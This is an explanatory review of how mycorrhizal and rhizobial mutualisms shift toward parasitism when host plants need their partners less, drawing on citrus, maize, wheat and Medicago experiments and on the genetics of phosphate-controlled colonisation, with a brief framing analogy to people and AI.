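# How mutualisms change when one partner needs the other less: mycorrhizal fungi, rhizobia, and people and AI

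## What the mutualism–parasitism continuum is and what it means to need a partner

A mutualism is a relationship between two species in which both do better than they would without each other. In parasitism, one gains and the other loses. Many mutualisms are between a larger organism, the host, and a smaller one that lives in or on it, the symbiont, and in many of these the two exchange nutrients. The same symbiont can help its host in one setting and harm it in another, often because the host has another source of what the symbiont provides. Farmers give crops such a source on a large scale when they fertilise fields. People and AI systems currently each use things the other supplies, so we can also ask how their relationship would change if one needed the other less. The terms biologists developed for plants and microbes are a useful place to start.

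### Phosphorus for carbon, nitrogen for carbon

Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi live partly inside plant roots and partly in the surrounding soil. According to *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (Kiers and van der Heijden, 2006), the association is 450 million years old and most land plants take part in it. It works because phosphorus hardly moves through soil. A root soon uses up the phosphorus in the thin layer of soil around it, but the fungus's threads, only 3–7 micrometres thick according to *Lights Off for Arbuscular Mycorrhiza*, reach up to several centimetres further. The fungus carries phosphorus back to the root cells, and the plant gives the fungus sugars and fats made by photosynthesis.

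Legumes such as clover, peas and soybeans have a second exchange with bacteria called rhizobia. Most of the air is nitrogen, but in a form that plants cannot use. Rhizobia live in nodules, small swellings on the legume's roots, where they convert this nitrogen into a usable form and feed on carbon compounds from the plant.

In both cases the plant gives up carbon for a mineral nutrient that it can also take directly from the soil if the soil holds enough.

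### The 1997 proposal

In August 1996, mycorrhiza researchers held a workshop in Berkeley, California, on whether these associations can be parasitic. Building on that discussion, Johnson, Graham and Smith (1997) proposed in *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism–parasitism continuum* that a fungus might count as parasitic when the symbiosis harms the plant more than it benefits it. On this view, associations lie on a continuum from net benefit to net harm, and a given pair of species can move along it.

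They thought that the plant's development or its environment could move an association to the harmful end of the continuum, and that genotype "possibly" could. Development matters because some annual plants grow poorly with the fungus when young and recover as they mature. Rich soil and deep shade are the usual environmental examples. The evidence on genotype looks firmer than "possibly" suggests. Smith and Smith (2011), in *What is the significance of the arbuscular mycorrhizal colonisation*, describe an experiment in which Hetrick and colleagues grew ten wheat cultivars in the same prairie soil without added phosphorus. The fungi's effect on growth ranged from slightly negative to highly positive, depending on the cultivar.

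Net benefit here means what the partner adds to the host's performance minus what the exchange takes away from it. The amount of carbon a plant gives a fungus is a poor measure of how much the exchange reduces the plant's performance. A plant with a fungus often grows less root, so some of that carbon would otherwise have gone to roots. Smith and Smith therefore object to quoting a respiratory carbon loss of 5–20% as the likely cause of poor growth.

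They would also drop the word "parasitism" from the continuum, because to many readers it implies a fungus that delivers nothing. Johnson and Graham (2013), in *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning*, replied that some fields use the word for a way of feeding and others for a relationship in which one side gains fitness and the other loses it. The second sense is the one that fits a scale of net effects, and a fungus that is parasitic in that sense may still bring its host a lot of phosphorus.

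### Need, and how fertiliser lowers it

A party's need for its partner is what it would lose if the partner's supply stopped, given what it can get from other sources. This need can fall even when the partner has not changed. Suppose a plant can use 10 milligrams of phosphorus before something else limits its growth. In poor soil, its roots collect 4 milligrams and the fungus brings 6, so without the fungus the plant would be 6 milligrams short. If a farmer then adds enough fertiliser for the roots to collect all 10 themselves, losing the fungus would no longer leave the plant short. The fungus would still bring 6 milligrams in poor soil, but in the fertilised field any carbon the plant still gives it produces no extra growth.

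The reasoning rests on the law of the minimum, which says that the scarcest required resource limits growth. More phosphorus does nothing for a plant that is short of nitrogen. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Mycorrhizal phenotypes and the Law of the Minimum*, applied the rule to both partners. Fungi and plants differ in their chemical make-up and in how well they take up each nutrient, so the fungi tend to be more short of nitrogen, and less short of phosphorus, than their hosts. A fungus should therefore be a good partner where phosphorus limits the plant, and a neutral or harmful one where nitrogen does. In their experiments with the prairie grass *Andropogon gerardii*, the fungi ranged from beneficial through neutral to harmful, in a pattern that supported the prediction. Shade also made the association less favourable, as expected when carbon is scarce.

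How fertiliser affects a plant's need for the fungus therefore depends on which nutrient it supplies. Phosphorus fertiliser should lower that need, but nitrogen fertiliser on phosphorus-poor soil may well raise it, because phosphorus then becomes the scarcest nutrient.

The effect of fertiliser on the host also differs from the effect of the partner on a fertilised host. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, a meta-analysis of studies on land and in the sea, found that almost everywhere, added nutrients benefit the photosynthesising partner to the detriment of the partner that feeds on its carbon. A plant can thrive in rich soil while its fungus declines, but that alone doesn't show whether the fungus has become a burden to the plant.

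### Without the partner, or never having had one

Calling a relationship a mutualism requires a comparison with the no-interaction baseline: how well each party would do if the other did not exist. de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005), in *Understanding Mutualism When There is Adaptation to the Partner*, showed that this comparison can mean two things. One can remove the partner and watch the same host genotype cope, which gives what they call the proximate response. Or one can compare the host with a genotype that has adapted to life without the partner, which gives the ultimate response. The gap between the two results is evolved dependence, the ability to do well alone that a lineage has lost by adapting to company:

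proximate response = ultimate response + evolved dependence

Suppose a host scores 10 with its partner and 6 when an experimenter removes the partner, while a related line that has adapted to living alone scores 11. The proximate response is +4 (10 − 6), the ultimate response is −1 (10 − 11), and evolved dependence is 5 (11 − 6). The host needs its partner now, but its lineage would have done better if it had never had one.

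Something close to this may have happened in a laboratory. The biologist Jeon watched bacteria infect a culture of the amoeba *Amoeba discoides*. At first many amoebae died and growth was slow. Five years later the ill effects had gone, and neither organism could survive without the other. De Mazancourt and colleagues see no evidence that the amoeba, though now dependent on the bacteria, ever gained anything over its uninfected ancestors. They suggest that plants that rely heavily on mycorrhizal fungi might similarly stay dependent on them after conditions change and the ultimate benefit has disappeared.

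For practical work they recommend the proximate response, since few experimenters can get hold of a host line that has adapted to solitude. Nearly all the figures on mycorrhizal fungi are of this kind. (Neither comparison gives the disagreement point of bargaining theory, which is what a party gets when talks with an existing partner fail, and which can lie below the no-interaction baseline.)

### Measuring the benefit

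The usual measure for plants is the mycorrhizal growth response, the percentage difference in growth between plants with the fungus and plants without it:

mycorrhizal growth response = 100 × (M − N) / N

The response is (M − N)/N, where M is the dry weight of plants with the fungus and N is the dry weight of plants without it. If plants weigh 12 grams with the fungus and 10 without, the response is +20%. If they weigh 9 grams with it and 10 without, the response is −10%, which biologists call a growth depression. Some biologists divide by M instead and call the result "dependency", which gives about +17% and −11% for the same two cases. The formulas differ most for plants that barely grow alone, because as N approaches zero, the first goes to infinity and the second to 100%.

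A baseline without fungi is easiest to create in pots. Researchers sterilise the soil, then add fungi to only some pots. Smith and Smith point out that in a field it is virtually impossible to eliminate the fungi without also disturbing soil chemistry and other microbes. They note that nearly every field plant with mycorrhizal relatives has fungi in its roots, so a plant without them is an artificial baseline there.

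The benefit to the plant may also depend on the amount of fungus in its roots. Gange and Ayres (1999), in *On the relation between arbuscular mycorrhizal colonization and plant 'benefit'*, proposed that benefit rises with colonisation (the share of root length that contains the fungus), reaches a peak and then falls, possibly below zero. In one of their hypothetical curves, the peak is at about 37% colonisation, so an experimenter who used a fungicide to cut colonisation from 60% to 10% might see no change in growth and wrongly conclude that the fungus has no effect. In their model, the peak can also move to lower colonisation as soil phosphorus rises, so the same level of colonisation could help a plant in poor soil and harm it in rich soil. The curve fitted their own data on thistles and fleabane reasonably well, though it left about a third of the variation unexplained.

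Measuring something other than growth can also lead to a different conclusion. The clearest demonstration uses a pot with a small side compartment, closed off by a nylon mesh that lets fungal threads through but keeps roots out. Experimenters put radioactive phosphorus in the compartment, and it can reach the plant only through the fungus. Smith and Smith report a trial of this kind with wheat in soil without added phosphorus. Plants with and without the fungus weighed the same, and each took up about 6 milligrams of phosphorus. But in the plants with the fungus, 4.5 of the 6 milligrams came through it, and uptake through the roots themselves dropped to 1.5.

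The fungus did not increase this wheat's growth or total phosphorus, even though it delivered three quarters of the phosphorus the wheat took up. How much the wheat needs the fungus may therefore depend on when it goes without. Wheat grown from seed without the fungus loses neither growth nor phosphorus, but wheat that lost its fungus halfway through the season might run short until its roots took over. The pot trial did not test that second case.

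The same set of experiments shows that the soil alone doesn't indicate whether the fungi will help or harm a plant. Three of four phosphorus fertilisers moved wheat's growth response from zero to between −17% and −20%, which is the expected direction. Tomato showed the opposite pattern, with a growth depression of 45% in soil with no added phosphorus that disappeared once the experimenters added some.

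Plants can differ in nutrient content even when they don't differ in growth. In *Phosphorus and Nitrogen Regulate Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis in Petunia hybrida*, unfertilised petunias grew no larger with the fungus but contained more nutrients, especially phosphorus, which might help them to grow or set seed later. Any such later benefit matters because natural selection acts on reproduction over a lifetime, but most pot experiments stop before the plants flower. Among the few that continued to harvest, Smith and Smith found some in which an early growth depression did not affect seed yield. Growth calculations can also leave out plants that die. *Ericoid mycorrhizal growth response is influenced by host plant phylogeny*, on the fungi that live with heathers and their relatives, began with 714 seedlings and excluded 61 from the growth calculation because they had died.

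A growth depression in young plants is therefore good evidence that the partnership harms them at that stage, but weak evidence that it reduces their lifetime success.

### Four things that can happen when need falls

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010), a review of how mutualisms break down, distinguishes shifts from mutualism to antagonism, switches to novel partners, and abandonment. When a host needs its partner less, it helps to divide the shift to antagonism into two cases, which may look alike in the field. The partner can start to do the host more harm than good without itself changing, or it can evolve to give less.

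To show that the same partner has become harmful on balance within the host's lifetime, an experimenter has to grow one host genotype with and without one symbiont strain, at low and high nutrient supply. The host must do better with the symbiont at low supply and worse with it at high supply, preferably in seed production as well as leaf growth. Since neither party has evolved, the harm should stop when the extra nutrients are removed.

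To show that a different partner has taken over, researchers need to identify which fungi or bacteria occupied the roots before and after the change, usually from DNA. Identification alone does not show that the new partners are worse. Researchers must also test partner quality, which is how much a given strain benefits a host under standard conditions. Partner quality is a property of the strain, whereas net benefit also depends on the host and the setting.

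The claim that a partner has evolved lower quality is the hardest to establish. If clover on fertilised plots gains less from its rhizobia than clover on unfertilised plots, the bacteria may have changed, or the clover may gain less only because it already has nitrogen. Measurements on the plots cannot separate these explanations, because the bacteria and the soil differ together. Researchers can separate them by collecting strains from both kinds of plot and testing them on the same host genotype in the same soil. If the strains from fertilised plots still do less for the plant, the difference lies in the bacteria. Growing all the strains in identical culture first guards against after-effects of the soil they came from.

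Even this leaves some doubt about the cause. De Mazancourt and colleagues note that populations with different histories usually differ in more than the factor of interest, so a convincing test needs several independent plots of each kind. It also needs to identify the strains, because a change in the mix of heritable types within one species is evolution, while the arrival of another species is a change of partner. This distinction is not always sharp in rhizobia, which can pass the genes for symbiosis from one lineage to another. A strain that has evolved to help its host less is not necessarily a parasite. If its effect on growth falls from +20% to +10%, the host is still better off with it.

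A partnership has ended only when the host no longer forms it. A plant that is sparsely colonised in a fertilised field has not ended the partnership, because it or its offspring may take up the fungus again in poorer soil. To find evidence of a permanent end, biologists search evolutionary trees for lineages that lack the symbiosis although their ancestors had it. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* used this method to identify about 25 independent cases in which seed plants gave up arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi completely.

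## Citrus and maize in phosphorus-rich soil

Much of the evidence that a mycorrhizal fungus can do its host more harm than good in phosphorus-rich soil comes from citrus. Orchard soils are often very rich in phosphorus, yet the fungi remain in the roots. Graham and Eissenstat (1998) reported in *Field evidence for the carbon cost of citrus mycorrhizas* that the fungi colonised 60–80% of root segments in mature orchards.

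### The carbon budget of a lemon seedling

Peng, Eissenstat and colleagues (1993), in *Growth depression in mycorrhizal citrus at high-phosphorus supply*, tried to find out where the carbon goes. They grew Volkamer lemon, a citrus rootstock, with and without the fungus *Glomus intraradices* at two levels of phosphorus supply. They measured how much carbon dioxide whole plants took in through photosynthesis and released through respiration. They also used the chemical make-up of root tissue, and the heat it gave off when burned, to estimate how much carbon the plants needed to build it.

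At the high phosphorus supply, seedlings with and without the fungus had similar phosphorus concentrations. Their shoots also took in and released similar amounts of carbon, but at 52 days after transplanting, the roots and soil of the colonised seedlings respired 37% more carbon per day. For each unit of carbon already in the plant, the uncolonised seedlings gained 20% more per day by the gas measurements and about 10% more by the growth measurements. Graham and Eissenstat put the reduction in relative growth rate (growth per unit of existing plant) in this experiment at up to 12%.

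The extra 37% can be broken down. If the roots and soil of an uncolonised seedling respire 100 units of carbon a day, those of a colonised one respire 137, and the extra 37 units divide roughly as follows:

- About 6 units go to building roots. Two thirds of this is the cost of making roots richer in fat, and the rest comes from faster root growth.
- About 17 units go to the upkeep of a larger root system, since the colonised seedlings had 19% more root by weight.
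- About 14 units are left over. They could have gone to maintaining the fungus inside the root and to growing and maintaining its threads in the soil.

Most of the extra carbon went into the plant's own roots. The fungus's share is therefore the remainder, which nobody measured directly. The larger root system is a disadvantage while phosphorus is plentiful, though it could be useful to the seedling later. The growth depression was also modest. On day 52, colonised and uncolonised seedlings were gaining weight at nearly the same daily rate.

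Graham, Duncan and Eissenstat (1997), in *Carbohydrate allocation patterns in citrus genotypes as affected by phosphorus nutrition*, extended the comparison to five kinds of citrus. They used one strain of the fungus and sterilised sandy soil, with either no added phosphorus or plenty of it. They harvested the plants after 125 days. This design is close to the test needed to show that the same partner has become harmful. The growth responses below come from the weight ratios they report. The last two columns give the amount, in relative units, of a fatty acid found in the fungus but not in citrus roots.

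| Citrus | Growth response, low phosphorus | Growth response, high phosphorus | Fungal fatty acid, low phosphorus | Fungal fatty acid, high phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkamer lemon | +710% | −1% | 14.8 | 3.0 |
| Sour orange | +640% | −2% | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Swingle citrumelo | +270% | −1% | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Carrizo citrange | +200% | −4% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Trifoliate orange | +20% | −9% | 5.5 | 1.0 |

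The benefit of the fungus disappeared at high phosphorus. Volkamer lemon seedlings had grown to eight times the weight with the fungus as without it, but with phosphorus they did equally well alone. It is less clear whether the fungus became harmful. All five responses at high phosphorus were negative, but with six seedlings per treatment the differences were not statistically significant.

The table also shows that trifoliate orange, which had the least fungus, lost the most growth. If the fungus slows growth by using up carbon, the citrus with the most fungus should have lost the most. The carbohydrate measurements are mixed. At high phosphorus, roots with more fungus had less sucrose relative to uncolonised roots, and Graham and colleagues infer that the sucrose was going to the fungus. However, the fine roots of Volkamer lemon stored more starch with the fungus than without it, which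 would be odd if the plant were short of carbon.

Graham and Eissenstat describe trials on citrus seedlings with several species of *Glomus* fungi. Species that were quick to colonise roots increased growth most when phosphorus was scarce but reduced it when phosphorus was plentiful. Slower colonisers supplied less phosphorus but also did less harm in rich soil. So a grower who picks the fungus that performs best in poor soil may be picking the one that reduces growth most after fertilising.

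### Orange trees in a Florida field

Seedlings in a greenhouse may not behave like trees in an orchard, so Graham and Eissenstat planted young Valencia orange trees in unfertilised, phosphorus-poor sand in Florida and followed them for 27 months. The rootstocks were four of the five citrus types in the table. Half the trees received a complete fertiliser and half received the same fertiliser without phosphorus. In each fertiliser group, half the trees also had their roots drenched with benomyl, a fungicide that suppresses mycorrhizal fungi. Each combination of rootstock, fertiliser and benomyl treatment had six replicate plots of three trees, for a total of 288 trees.

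They predicted that without phosphorus fertiliser, benomyl would slow growth, because the trees would lose the phosphorus that the fungus brought. With fertiliser, they expected benomyl to speed growth, because the trees would stop giving carbon to the fungus and lose nothing they needed. If both predictions had come true, the trial would have shown that the fungus helped the trees grow without fertiliser and slowed their growth with it.

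Only the second did. Benomyl increased growth from the fourteenth month onwards whether or not the trees had received phosphorus. After 27 months, the stems of the treated trees were thicker than those of untreated trees by these amounts:

| Rootstock | With phosphorus fertiliser | Without phosphorus fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Swingle citrumelo | 17.4% | 11.5% |
| Trifoliate orange | 10.5% | 9.8% |
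| Sour orange | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Volkamer lemon | 2.0% (not significant) | 9.0% |

On the three slower-growing rootstocks, the gain was 5–17%. It was somewhat larger with fertiliser, as expected from the continuum, but on Volkamer lemon it was smaller. Across the whole trial, the effect of benomyl did not differ detectably with fertilisation (P = 0.42, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance 42% of the time if fertiliser made no difference).

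The reason is that no tree ran short of phosphorus. Leaf phosphorus stayed at or above 0.10%, the threshold for deficiency, in every treatment, and the phosphorus fertiliser did not increase growth. Graham and Eissenstat suggest this was because the trees came from a heavily fertilised nursery with phosphorus already stored in their tissues, grew slowly, and already had some fungus in their roots, which may have kept delivering phosphorus despite the benomyl. The trial shows that the fungus harmed well-supplied trees, but not that fertilising turned a helpful fungus into a harmful one, because the unfertilised trees did not need the fungus either.

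Over three seasons, the fertilised trees also had as many colonised root segments as the unfertilised ones, even though plants can suppress the fungi when phosphorus is plentiful, as *Soil to Cytoplasm* describes. But these counts may miss a real decline in colonisation. In the five-citrus experiment, visual counts also barely changed with phosphorus, while the fungal fatty acid in Volkamer lemon roots fell by four fifths.

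Benomyl is also an imperfect tool. By the third season, among fertilised trees on Swingle citrumelo, it had lowered colonisation only from 90% of root segments to about 70%. Yet it thickened the stems by 17%, so either the fungus slows growth greatly or benomyl did something else too. Graham and Eissenstat looked for the one citrus root disease that benomyl is known to control and found none in the soil. In an earlier greenhouse trial, the fungicide had no direct effect on seedlings without fungi. They also point out that the benefit faded first on Volkamer lemon, whose fast-growing roots soon spread beyond the drenched soil. That is consistent with the fungus slowing growth, but any other effect of benomyl in the soil would have faded in the same way.

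They had predicted gains of 9–14% from the seedling experiments and consider the field result remarkably consistent with this prediction. The results agree less closely than they appear to, because the seedling experiments measured growth depression and the field trial measured stem diameter. A stem 17% thicker is about 37% larger in cross-section. The trial also did not measure fruit, which growers would care about and which would be the closest measure of reproductive success.

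Maize trials in the North American Midwest, cited by Graham and Eissenstat, give some support. Under heavy phosphate fertiliser, maize yielded 1,000 kilograms per hectare more in tilled fields than in untilled ones. Tillage breaks up the fungal threads in the soil and slows colonisation, so the maize could have yielded more because it gave less carbon to the fungi. But tillage also warms the seedbed, which could explain the extra yield equally well. Suppressing the fungi does not always help the plant. In a native grassland in Alberta, Shore and Cahill used benomyl to halve colonisation in plains rough fescue, with no overall effect on the grass. That grassland had not been given phosphorus as an orchard is, so the result does not contradict the citrus trial, but it does limit how far one can generalise about field plants.

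### Maize seedlings with and without phosphorus

*Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis Imposes a Net Carbon Cost on Maize* (Dau, Wongkaew and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss than any of the citrus work. The researchers grew one maize hybrid in pots of washed sand for 22 days, with and without the fungus *Rhizophagus irregularis*. They watered the pots with a complete nutrient solution, solutions lacking phosphorus, zinc or both, or pure water, with six replicates of each.

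With full nutrients, the fungus cut total dry weight by 29.7%, from 4.91 to 3.45 grams. Root weight fell by 47.5%, stem weight by 19.0% and leaf weight by 8.6%. When the solution lacked only phosphorus, the fungus increased leaf weight instead. The paper reports this increase as 23.5%, but its leaf weights are 0.39 grams without the fungus and 0.51 with it, an increase of about 31% by the usual formula.

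This looks like the change of sign that the orange trees did not show, but the other treatments complicate it:

| Solution | Total weight without fungus | Total weight with fungus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nutrients | 4.91 g | 3.45 g | −30% |
| No zinc | 4.18 g | 3.91 g | −6% (not significant) |
| No phosphorus | 1.42 g | 1.51 g | +6% (not significant) |
| No phosphorus or zinc | 1.70 g | 1.33 g | −22% |
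| Water only | 1.09 g | 0.87 g | −20% |

When only phosphorus was missing, the gain was limited to the leaves, and the plants as a whole were not significantly heavier. When phosphorus and zinc were both missing, the fungus reduced total weight by about a fifth, so the partnership could harm maize in phosphorus-poor sand too. This may be because the washed sand probably held very little phosphorus for the fungus to reach. Dau and colleagues suggest that severe shortage also stunted the fungus.

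The loss was also inconsistent where phosphorus was plentiful. Leaving out zinc removed the effect on the roots without changing the phosphorus supply. If the loss depended on phosphorus alone, it should have appeared both with and without zinc.

It is also hard to attribute the loss to extra carbon use by plants with the fungus, because Dau and colleagues weighed the plants but did not measure carbon. In the lemon seedlings, nearly half of the extra respiration came from maintaining a larger root system. That cannot explain the loss in maize, which had a much smaller root system with the fungus than without it. The control pots are another weakness, because they received nothing in place of the 30 grams of sand-and-soil mixture that carried the fungus into the other pots. Dau and colleagues consider the effect negligible because the mixture made up only 3% of each pot's contents.

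The maize experiment covered only 22 days, and the seedlings received the fungus on day 7. They lived with it for about two weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have caught up before producing grain. In *Using High-Throughput Phenotyping to Explore Growth Responses to Mycorrhizal Fungi and Zinc*, the same fungus reduced shoot growth in tomato, barley and the legume *Medicago*, but the difference took between 33 and 43 days to become visible. The paper also notes that few studies explore neutral or negative responses, perhaps because of publication bias. If so, both growth depression and cases in which the fungus makes no difference may be more common than the literature suggests.

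Experiments with more than two phosphorus levels can show a gradual decline in the fungus's benefit. *Arbuscular mycorrhiza alters the nutritional requirements in Salvia miltiorrhiza* describes a trial of a species of sage at four levels. The fungus increased shoot growth at the lower three levels and made no significant difference at the highest. It increased root growth only in soil that received no phosphorus fertiliser. As the plant's need fell, the benefit shrank towards zero but did not become a clear loss, which resembles the results for citrus seedlings more than those for maize.

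### Carbon drain or hidden phosphorus

An exchange between two pairs of researchers in 2012 and 2013 arose partly from the question of why a plant would grow worse with a fungus. Johnson and Graham had read recent work, including some by Smith and Smith, as questioning whether the mutualism–parasitism continuum was valid. Smith and Smith (2013) replied in *How useful is the mutualism-parasitism continuum of arbuscular mycorrhizal functioning?* that this was a misunderstanding, largely about terminology. They wrote that their research had overturned some past ideas about the balance of resources that plants and fungi trade, but did not challenge the continuum itself.

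Giving carbon to a mycorrhizal fungus may harm a plant very little if the plant's photosynthesis can meet the fungus's demand. Smith and colleagues raised this objection in 2009 to the older idea that a plant loses when the carbon it gives up is worth more than the phosphorus it receives. Friede, Unger and colleagues (2016) summarise the objection in *Conditions Promoting Mycorrhizal Parasitism Are of Minor Importance for Competitive Interactions*. A plant whose growth is limited by something other than carbon may have more sugar than it can use.

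Smith and Smith's alternative starts from cases like their wheat trial, in which the roots took up less phosphorus when the fungus was present. The fungus made up the difference, so its contribution would have appeared to be zero in a comparison of the plants' total phosphorus uptake with and without it.

The same mechanism could also make a plant worse off. Suppose a plant's roots collect 6 milligrams of phosphorus without the fungus. With the fungus, they collect only 2, and the fungus, which has colonised the roots sparsely, delivers 3. The plant may then grow less because it has 1 milligram less phosphorus, even though the fungus supplies most of what it has. This could happen even if the carbon the plant gives the fungus had no effect on its growth.

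If carbon drain causes the poor growth, a colonised plant should grow worse than an uncolonised one with the same phosphorus content, and extra carbon should help it. If reduced uptake by the roots is the cause instead, the plant should be short of phosphorus, and fertiliser should cure the problem.

The citrus evidence favours the explanation that the fungus slows growth by taking carbon from the plant. The lemon seedlings at high supply had similar phosphorus concentrations with and without the fungus. In *Carbon economy of sour orange in relation to mycorrhizal colonization*, Eissenstat, Graham and colleagues compared colonised seedlings with uncolonised ones that received one, two or five times the standard phosphorus supply, to match plants by phosphorus status. According to Graham and Eissenstat, the colonised seedlings grew more slowly than uncolonised ones of equivalent status. The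 field trial also supports this explanation, because the trees treated with benomyl grew faster despite having less phosphorus in their leaves. *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning* also cites Jifon, Graham and colleagues (2002), who found that raising carbon dioxide, which gives plants more carbon, reduced the growth depression of citrus at high phosphorus.

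Other plants fit the carbon explanation less well. The tomatoes' growth depression disappeared with added phosphorus, as if the fungus had left them short of it. In barley, Grace and colleagues (2009), cited by Friede and colleagues, could not attribute the growth loss to either the extent of colonisation or the fungus's phosphorus uptake, so neither carbon loss nor phosphorus shortage explained it well. *Arbuscular Mycorrhiza Stimulates Biological Nitrogen Fixation in Two Medicago spp* reports that, as phosphorus supply rose, colonised plants took up more phosphorus without growing more. The paper concludes that something else had become scarce, most likely carbon. This is a reasonable inference from the law of the minimum, but the paper identifies carbon only by elimination.

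Both mechanisms probably occur. Reduced uptake by the roots better explains reduced growth where phosphorus is scarce or moderate, since a plant in very rich soil can lose some uptake and still have enough. In rich orchard soils, the loss of carbon to the fungus is a more plausible cause. Even there, the size of its effect is uncertain, because the five citrus types did not lose growth in proportion to the fungus they carried.

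By 2013 the two sides agreed that the trade in resources is a key determinant of costs and benefits and that the environment strongly influences the outcome. Johnson and Graham regarded the net effect as an emergent property of all the interactions together, which researchers cannot accurately predict from carbon costs and phosphorus benefits alone. They wanted researchers to measure the fitness of both plant and fungus in ecologically realistic settings. Smith and Smith asked how much the continuum helps researchers design experiments that separate those interactions.

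The continuum helps describe outcomes and gives a reason to expect them to differ between rich and poor soil. Predicting what fertiliser will do to a particular crop also requires knowing why the fungus is harming it. Adding phosphorus should help a plant whose roots have reduced their own phosphorus uptake too far, but not one that is losing carbon to the fungus.

### Does a costly fungus change which plant wins?

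A plant that grows slightly worse with a fungus may still do well if its neighbours suffer more. Friede and colleagues tested this in a sand pit in Bielefeld, Germany, with two grassland species. Mouse-ear hawkweed has coarse roots and relies heavily on mycorrhizal fungi, while grey hair-grass has extensive fine roots and can live without the fungi. The plants grew in 360 plots for 14 weeks, alone or with six neighbours of either species.

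Each plot had either full light or shade, and received nitrogen fertiliser, phosphorus fertiliser or none. Friede and colleagues expected the fungus to be most helpful in full light with added nitrogen and most harmful in shade with added phosphorus. They also expected hawkweed to compete less well against the grass as the fungus became more parasitic, because hawkweed seemed less able to limit the fungus.

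For plants growing alone, the fungus's effect depended far more on the species than on the conditions. Hawkweed weighed about 0.42 grams with the fungus and 0.08 without it, and benefited from it in every treatment. The grass weighed about 1.8 grams with the fungus and 4.5 without it, and did worse with it in every treatment. Shade and phosphorus fertiliser also reduced the growth of grass that had no fungus, so most of their effect did not come from the partnership. Phosphorus may have harmed the grass by making nitrogen scarcer in sand that already held little of it.

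The parasitic conditions did not reverse the competition either. Friede and colleagues scored how strongly neighbours suppressed a plant, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete suppression. With the fungus, the grass suppressed hawkweed by about 0.68, and hawkweed suppressed the grass by about 0.21. Without it, the scores were 0.55 and 0.04. The grass was the stronger competitor in both cases, and shade and phosphorus did not weaken hawkweed further. Under those conditions, the grass fared worse with the fungus when beside hawkweed, but it remained the larger plant.

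Neighbouring plants had a greater influence on colonisation. The fungus occupied about 2% of the grass's root length when the grass grew alone and about 20% when it grew beside hawkweed, probably because the fungus spread from the hawkweed's roots. Phosphorus fertiliser barely changed colonisation in either species. So a plant that gains nothing from the fungus may carry more of it because of its neighbour, however much phosphorus the soil contains.

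The fungus may not have caused all of the grass's loss. The grass weighed 60% less with the fungus even when only 2% of its root length was colonised, which makes a large carbon drain unlikely. Friede and colleagues suspect that the fungus competed with the grass for nitrogen. But the plants without the fungus grew in sand that had been steamed to kill it, and steaming can release nutrients and remove other microbes. Friede and colleagues returned some microbes to the sand, but that would not undo a change in its chemistry. The pit also had only four separate compartments, two of them steamed and two shaded, so differences between compartments could account for part of the fungus's apparent effect. The comparison between fertilisers is more reliable, because plots with different fertilisers shared compartments.

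## How plants cut back on fungi and bacteria when nutrients are plentiful

Phosphorus fertiliser barely changed how much fungus the plants in the Bielefeld sand pit carried, and citrus roots stay colonised in rich soil, but other plants respond far more strongly. In *The effects of soil phosphorus and zinc availability on plant responses*, Nguyen, Cavagnaro and Watts-Williams (2019) grew *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, in 120 pots with three levels of phosphorus and four of zinc, with and without the fungus *Rhizophagus irregularis*. After 36 days, the fungus occupied 75.8% of root length in pots given neither nutrient, but only 8.7% in one of the high-phosphorus treatments. That treatment also included some zinc, which lowered colonisation too, so phosphorus may not account for the whole difference.

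Some of the fall may also be dilution, because the fertilised plants had much larger root systems. If roots grow to nine times their size and the fungus doesn't grow, colonisation falls to a ninth. But dilution cannot explain a second experiment on the same species. *High phosphate reduces host ability to develop arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Balzergue, Chabaud and colleagues, 2013) compared plants given two nutrient solutions, one with 500 times as much phosphate as the other. Colonisation was 62% at low phosphate and under 2% at high phosphate, although root weight did not differ significantly.

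### How phosphorus status controls colonisation

Plants control colonisation partly through the same genetic switch that runs their other responses to phosphorus shortage, such as making more of the proteins that take up phosphate. PHR proteins turn the relevant genes on, and SPX proteins hold PHR back. Schmidt, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Starve or share?*, describe the sequence:

1. In a cell with plenty of phosphate, a small signalling molecule called InsP8 binds to SPX proteins.
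2. The SPX proteins then attach to PHR proteins and keep them out of the nucleus or off the DNA.
3. When phosphate runs low, the amount of InsP8 falls and the cell breaks down its SPX proteins, which frees PHR.
4. PHR binds to a short DNA sequence beside many genes and switches them on, including genes that the plant needs for the symbiosis.

Some of these genes help make strigolactones, compounds that roots release into the soil. Strigolactones attract the fungi and make their threads branch, at concentrations as low as 10⁻¹³ moles per litre according to *Soil to Cytoplasm*. A root with plenty of phosphorus releases less strigolactone, so fewer fungi reach it.

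The control extends across the whole plant. In experiments described in *Soil to Cytoplasm*, researchers split the roots of pea plants between two compartments and gave phosphate to only one. Colonisation and strigolactone release fell in the other compartment as well. The shoot probably sends a signal to the roots, but biologists have not settled whether the signal is a hormone, a small RNA molecule or phosphate itself.

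Das, Paries and colleagues (2022), in *PHOSPHATE STARVATION RESPONSE transcription factors enable arbuscular mycorrhiza symbiosis*, tested the role of PHR in rice. At low phosphate, the fungus colonised ordinary rice well but rarely entered the roots of mutants without a working PHR2 gene. At higher phosphate, it hardly colonised ordinary rice. But in rice engineered to make extra PHR2, it occupied 40% of root length at a medium phosphate level and 20% at a high one. The extra PHR2 partly overcame the effect of phosphate, probably because the SPX proteins could not inhibit all of it.

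PHR2 also prepares the root before any fungus arrives. Das and colleagues listed 205 genes with a known or likely role in the symbiosis, and almost 70% of them were less active in the mutants. Many were less active even in roots that had never been exposed to the fungus. The mutants also released at most half as much of the three measured strigolactones as normal plants. Adding a synthetic strigolactone significantly increased colonisation, but the researchers attribute only part of the mutants' difficulty to the shortage of strigolactones. The rest probably comes from the lower activity of genes that the root needs to let the fungus in and exchange nutrients with it.

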